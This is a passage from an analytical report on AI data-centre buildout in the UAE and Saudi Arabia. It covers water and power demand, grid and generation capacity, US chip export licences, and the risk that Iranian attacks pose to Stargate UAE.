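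The amount of water needed is manageable too. Abu Dhabi's Taweelah plant can desalinate about 900,000 cubic metres a day, and a gigawatt of chips would need 4 to 8% of that. The whole 5 GW campus could need up to 39%, which would be a major new demand on a system that also supplies households. Using recycled wastewater would reduce that demand. Khazna's strategy chief told Arab News that the company relies heavily on recycled rather than drinking water. According to Intelligent CIO Middle East, Khazna also uses evaporation to assist its chillers.

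G42 and its partners have not published how much water the Abu Dhabi campus will use. If they choose dry cooling to limit water use, they will spend more on equipment and electricity. *Moving bits instead of watts* estimates that water constraints add at most $1.50 per watt to construction costs. For a gigawatt, that would be $1.5 billion, or 4% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE.

### A quarter of the country's electricity

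The UAE used 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in the press release on IT Business Net. A constant load of 5 GW would use 43.8 TWh a year, which matches Zanon's estimate of a quarter of current demand. But that figure leaves out cooling if the 5 GW covers only IT power. The first phase's capacity seems to be counted that way, since its 100,000 GB300 chips alone would draw about 195 MW. If the full 5 GW is IT power, the campus would use 51.7 TWh a year at a PUE of 1.18, or 30% of current demand.

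Published forecasts include very little of this demand. In March 2026, Wood Mackenzie expected the UAE's data centers to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. According to its press release, EWEC, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's power and water, has planned with a similar figure. Stargate UAE alone would use 10.3 TWh at full load and 7.2 TWh at 70%. The forecast growth of about 3 TWh would cover only its first 200 MW and about 90 MW more at full load.

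According to the press release, the gap exists because the forecast covers the space that banks, telecom companies and cloud providers rent, and leaves out AI campuses. That is plausible, but the release is aimed at companies that sell equipment to data centers, and those companies gain from higher expectations. The same caution applies to a survey for Adipec, Abu Dhabi's energy conference, in which 81% of energy executives said that current forecasts underestimate AI's demand for power (Essaid, 2026, *AI power demand underestimated, say 81% of energy executives*).

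Longer-range plans leave more room for data centres. Abu Dhabi expects its power demand to double by 2050 and its generating capacity to reach 50 GW (Rahman, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*). Doubling in 24 years is about 3% growth a year. If demand across the UAE grew at that rate, Stargate UAE would take up two years of growth, and the full campus about nine.

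### Summer peaks

Yearly electricity totals understate the difficulty of supplying data centers, because air conditioning pushes demand on Gulf grids to a peak in summer and many power plants stand idle in winter. A data center runs all year. In January it can use that spare capacity, but in August the utility needs enough capacity for the center's full load on top of everyone else's.

Christopher Gooding, an energy analyst writing in the newsletter MEES, therefore wants utilities to connect AI data centers only if the data centers agree to cut power use when the grid is under stress. Operators could postpone some work, such as training models. Abu Dhabi has some experience with this approach. Its 2025 demand response project, which gets customers to use less at peak times, lowered the peak by 401 MW (TradeArabia, November 2026), twice the IT power of Stargate UAE's first phase.

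Gooding is right that voluntary schemes will not be enough. At Carnegie's prices, a data center earns about $2,700 for each megawatt-hour its chips use, while the electricity costs less than $100, so no ordinary tariff would be high enough to make an operator switch off. Under a binding rule, stopping for the grid's 100 worst hours of the year would cost just over 1% of revenue, and on-site batteries or generators could avoid most of that loss.

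### Barakah, solar power and gas

The UAE has the Gulf's only nuclear plant, the 5.6 GW Barakah. It cost about $5 million per megawatt, which Alexander puts at less than a third of the cost of the newest American reactor. Running 90% of the time, it would produce 44 TWh a year, about as much as 5 GW of chips would use, not counting cooling. But other customers already use that power. If the campus contracts for some of it, other plants, mostly gas-fired, will have to produce more for everyone else. A second plant like it would also come too late, since Barakah's construction began in 2012 and its fourth reactor only entered commercial operation in 2024.

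Solar power is faster to build. In October 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, broke ground on the 5.2 GW solar plant that the emirate had reassigned from hydrogen to data centers. It includes a 19 GWh battery and should be complete in 2027, Alexander reports. The panels will reach 5.2 GW, enough for the whole campus, only in full sun. If they average a quarter of that over the year, they will produce 11.4 TWh, slightly more than Stargate UAE would use at full load. The battery could run Stargate UAE for 16 hours, long enough for a night but not for several dusty or cloudy days.

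The project can supply roughly the first gigawatt, and the campus would need about five like it. It should also be ready in time, since Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028. The rest of the campus will probably also need new gas plants, at least as backup. The turbines may be hard to get, because the few manufacturers that supply the world have several years of orders.

### Saudi Arabia's grid

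Saudi Arabia wants 3 GW of data centers by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026). The 2030 target may require another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity. Cooling accounts for part of that range, since 3 GW of IT power needs 3.5 GW at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.18 and 4.5 GW at 1.5. *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) gives 3 GW as the 2030 target for Humain alone, well above the 1.9 GW in other accounts of its plans.

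Gooding argues that grids more often lack the means to deliver power to a particular place than the plants to generate it. A large data center needs high-voltage lines, substations, rights of way and enough spare equipment to keep running when one part fails. The Saudi Electricity Company invested 74 billion riyals (about $20 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, about 60% of it in the grid.

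Two loans that Humain signed with the state's National Infrastructure Fund on November 8, 2026 show how the cost of grid infrastructure compares with the cost of chips. CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) reports that one provides up to $373 million for substations, transmission and grid connections that could serve 1 GW of IT power, while the other provides up to $293 million for chips that draw about 25 MW. The chip loan is 31 times as large per megawatt, and it probably covers less than half the cost of the chips, judging by Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE.

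If the $373 million pays for most of the grid work, connecting a gigawatt costs about 1% as much as the finished data center, so building the connection early is a cheap way to avoid delays, even if some of it goes unused for years. But the size of the grid connection is a poor measure of how much compute Saudi Arabia will have. In January the fund and Humain announced a non-binding framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW. Ten months later, the first binding loan for chips covers a tenth of that capacity.

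### Can state utilities build faster?

Alexander responds to these concerns by pointing to state ownership of the power system, which also lets large customers sign long-term supply contracts. He says major energy projects in the Gulf can go from conception to operation within a few years. In the United States, connecting a new power plant to the grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

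New grids and buildings can also be designed for AI from the start. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power use can swing within fractions of a second. These swings strain generators, batteries and cooling systems. The electrical equipment maker ABB told the Emirati daily Al Bayan in August 2026 that the Gulf can add batteries and protective switches while its data centers are still being designed, whereas older sites need complicated changes. ABB sells such equipment, but it is usually easier to install before a site opens.

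State control speeds up decisions and permits more than it speeds up deliveries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the wait for a large transformer in North America averages more than two years and can reach five. Transformers of this size are custom-made, and Gulf utilities buy them in the same world market. They can order before a customer has signed because the state bears the risk that no customer comes. That approach seems to be working for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, with the Masdar project already under construction, but the UAE has not yet said which power plants will supply the other four gigawatts.

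## Dependence on American chips and exposure to attack

A Gulf utility can get transformers early by ordering and paying for them, but buying AI chips also requires the US government's agreement. American companies design the leading chips, and US rules require a licence to export them to a particular buyer unless the government has exempted that buyer. In 2025 G42 was looking to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm to supply part of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). All three are American, so buying from them could make G42 less dependent on Nvidia, but it would still depend on the US government.

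The alternative to American chips is Chinese ones, which need more power for the same work, though that matters less where electricity is cheap. But CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a think tank report from early 2025, argued that China could not match the American combination of chips, models and cloud services at scale. Buying Chinese chips would also break the bargain that gives the UAE access to American ones.

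### The bargain of May 2025

American statements about the agreement don't include the number of chips. That number comes from unnamed people who described a draft to Reuters and Bloomberg, whose reports appeared in Malay Mail (2025) and Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The published terms in the table come from the U.S. Department of Commerce and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).

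| Subject | Published terms | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | None given | 500,000 of the most advanced Nvidia chips a year, from 2025 to at least 2027 and perhaps 2030 |
| Who gets them | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | 20% for G42, 80% for American companies |
| Investment | The UAE invests in, builds or finances US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own | The UAE invests in the American data centers of OpenAI's Stargate venture |
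| China | The UAE aligns its security rules with American ones and prevents diversion of US technology | The UAE cuts its AI ties with China |

An earlier American plan allowed only about 100,000 chips a year. Some officials felt that the United States got too little in return for the increase, especially on China, and that the security conditions lacked detail, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

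The investment clause limits how far the UAE can catch up with the United States, because for each gigawatt it builds at home, the UAE has to help pay for another in America. Based on Epoch AI's cost figure for Stargate UAE, 5 GW in the UAE would cost about $190 billion. The matching American sites would cost about the same, though other investors can share both costs.

G42 has made visible concessions on China. It told CSIS researchers that it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 to $2 billion. CSIS had doubts, partly because the stakes reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, oversees Lunate and chairs G42. Another worry is that a Chinese company could use G42's chips over the internet, so G42 is testing a system that tracks the work on its machines and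 shows American officials who is using them.

### Licences and deliveries

The first licences, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle, while G42 was still negotiating, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In November, the US Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. G42's limit is about a third of the 100,000 chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE, or 70% if the department was counting GB300 modules, which hold two chips each.

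Chips had reached Saudi Arabia by January 2026. In May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington confirmed that a first batch had reached the UAE and more were on the way, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Neither government has said how many chips have arrived.

On July 10, 2026, the United States eased its export rules for the UAE. Many reports presented this as the end of licensing, which Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a law firm's note, corrects. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moves the UAE into a group of favored countries. For the others in that group, the government does not enforce the licence requirement for AI chips. For the UAE it still does, except for these buyers:

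- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with no expiry date

The rule sets no quota, so the exempt companies can buy as many chips as they can get. To keep buying freely after April, G42 has to become an American company or persuade the Commerce Department to renew its approval. This deadline prompted its talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* points out that the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States but still has no permanent access to chips.

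The rule does not help Saudi Arabia. Humain has an allowance of 35,000 chips, and its latest order, for about 27,000 Nvidia chips, fits only if it has used little of that allowance so far. Its first agreement with Nvidia began with 18,000 chips, so the two orders total about 45,000. Humain may therefore need another licence, depending on how the department counts.

### How many chips fill 5 GW

Humain expects its 27,000 chips to use up to 84 MW, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a 5 GW campus would hold about 1.6 million chips. The first phase of Stargate UAE has 2 kilowatts per chip, perhaps because Humain is buying newer chips or including cooling in its figure.

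| Basis | Power per chip | Chips for 5 GW | Years of the whole reported quota | Years of G42's fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's 84 MW order | 3.1 kW | 1.6 million | 3.2 | 16 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 2.0 kW | 2.5 million | 5 | 25 |

Newer chips tend to draw more power and do more computation, so a gigawatt supports fewer of them. A fixed quota on the number of chips therefore allows more total power and computation with each generation.

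So far, construction seems to have limited the UAE more than the chip quota has. Two years of the reported quota would be a million chips, enough to use at least 2 GW, but the first 200 MW of data halls are only now due to open.

The Gulf will still need American permission to buy chips after the campus is full, because chips have to be replaced much sooner than power plants, which last for decades. Carnegie's model assumes a four-year replacement cycle. At that rate, a campus with 1.6 million chips would need 400,000 new ones a year to stay up to date, or 80% of the reported quota.

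### Who needs whom

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's expectation that G42 will own the chips in Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the five-gigawatt campus. If G42 owns all the chips in that gigawatt, American companies would have to own all the chips in the other four for the reported split to hold. G42's whole share would then serve OpenAI, unless OpenAI left some of the capacity for G42's own cloud. Epoch AI projects about 2 million H100-equivalents for the full first gigawatt, more than the 1 to 1.5 million that Bloomberg reported for G42 over the life of the deal.

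As of September 2025, none of the other prospective tenants had signed. Semafor reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were in talks, with Google and Microsoft the furthest along.

TNW sees this as dependence, because each concession by G42 won only temporary permission and Washington now wants to decide who owns the company as well as where the chips go. CSIS similarly describes the American strategy as conditional access to computing power.

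Others argue that the United States also needs the Gulf. The UAE Embassy quotes Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, as doubting that America can win the AI race without partners that have a lot of capital and energy. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks Gulf data centers built on American technology would help the United States outcompete China across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry about the bargaining power that McGurk and Soliman welcome.

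The UAE had some bargaining power in July. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for easing the controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also points to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. But this is weak evidence that hosting compute brings influence, because Stargate UAE had no chips running yet and the UAE's bargaining power came from its military cooperation and money.

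Hosting could add to that influence later. American companies with tens of billions of dollars of chips in Abu Dhabi would want Washington to defend the emirate, and cutting off chip supplies to the whole country would hurt them. However, the July rule exempts buyers by name, so Washington can cut off G42's supply without restricting its American tenants, which leaves G42 much the weaker side on supply.

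The UAE's access to American chips is also contested in Washington. A minority staff report of the Senate Banking Committee notes that UAE-affiliated investors put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the president's inauguration. It lists chip access among at least ten later decisions that benefited the UAE. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has denied a link, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct, according to TNW. But the UAE's access depends heavily on the current administration and may not continue under the next one.

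### The war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a large campaign of strikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in September Amazon was still reporting disruption to its cloud services in the region, according to The Straits Times.

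In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its location, which had not been public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has itself come under attack. An American-run data center near an American base is an obvious target for Iran, so the US presence that should protect the campus also makes it more likely to be attacked.

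The United States and Iran reached an interim deal in June, which Al-Monitor described as the end of the war (2026, *Iran says deal to end Mideast war 'declaration of US defeat'*). By then, the fighting had deeply shaken Gulf confidence in American protection, according to Nakhoul (2026, *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war*). Strikes resumed, and both sides paused again in late July (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire*). In August, a senior Iranian source said talks to revive the June deal had made no progress (Hafezi and Elwelly, 2026, *Iran says no progress on reviving interim peace deal with US*).

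There was still no settlement in early December. President Trump ruled out further agreements with Iran, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defense pact (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, *Trump rules out Iran deal; Saudi Arabia, Qatar deepen defence ties*). Iran reported more explosions on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, and Saudi Arabia intercepted a missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at Riyadh (Pavithran, Menon and Lacsina, *Iran reports more tanker blasts in Hormuz; Saudi Arabia intercepts Houthi missile*). Humain wants to build its next 100 MW in Riyadh.

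### Spreading out the campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first attacks. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5 GW project. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of the single campus. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection.

The changes under discussion include missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Officials are also considering putting some data centers underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside the mountains in the UAE's north and northeast. G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review. Both the report and G42's statement can be true, since the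 first phase can go ahead as planned while the later ones change.

A finished 100 MW hall costs about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Spreading halls over several sites limits what one successful attack can destroy, but it gives the UAE more places to defend, and each site needs its own power lines and substations. Dividing the chips among a few large sites would still be enough for most customers, because answering users' requests doesn't require all the chips to be in one place, though training a single very large model is easier when they are close together.

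Spreading out the data centers helps less if they all depend on the same power plants. An attack on a power plant or major substation could idle a gigawatt of chips without damaging any of them. Backup generators help during short outages, but large electrical equipment can take much longer to repair.

Reuters could not establish how close the UAE is to a final plan, or what the changes would do to the cost and schedule.

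### What the war costs a data center

In the Carnegie model, the UAE had a prewar lead of 3.5%, or about $350 million, which even a modest delay would erase. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay costs a 100 MW American site $353 million.

In their war scenarios, a short war leaves the UAE 1.7% behind the United States, and a long one leaves it 7.8% behind and sixth of the ten countries. The short war sets the UAE back 5.2 percentage points, about as much as a one-year delay, and the long war sets it back 11.3 points. An 18-month delay would set an American site back 8.8%, so the long scenario presumably involves a longer delay or higher costs as well. In a separate estimate, an 18-month delay drops the UAE to fourth place.

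Fighting still flares up nine months after the war began, which makes the long scenario more plausible than it was when Carnegie published the model in June. But the model's results depend most on how late the chips start running, and the first phase of Stargate UAE has roughly kept to its schedule. The four gigawatts without a final plan are much more likely to be delayed.

Insurance could cost as much as a delay. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover or carry the risk themselves. G42 and its partners have not published what they pay. If war cover cost 1% of the value of a gigawatt site each year, the premium would be $379 million, slightly more than the $364 million a year that the site would save on electricity compared with Texas at published prices. At the same rate, twelve years of cover for a 100 MW site would have a present value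 of about $320 million, nearly all of the UAE's prewar lead.

The Emirati state could insure the sites itself, just as it can sell them cheap power. It would then risk very large losses to attract customers, some of whom would still worry about interruptions that compensation can't undo. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states, which had long presented themselves as safe havens.

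Alexander accepts that the war has clouded the region's economic outlook but thinks the Gulf keeps its main advantages in AI. Its sovereign funds still earn dividends, and higher oil prices could leave some Gulf states better off.

He is probably right about the Gulf's resources, but a redesign during a war threatens the UAE's speed of building, and those resources can't replace that speed. His case is stronger for the Gulf as an investor. Iranian drones can't reach the data centers it helps to fund in the United States and France, and the chips there don't need an American licence for export to the UAE.
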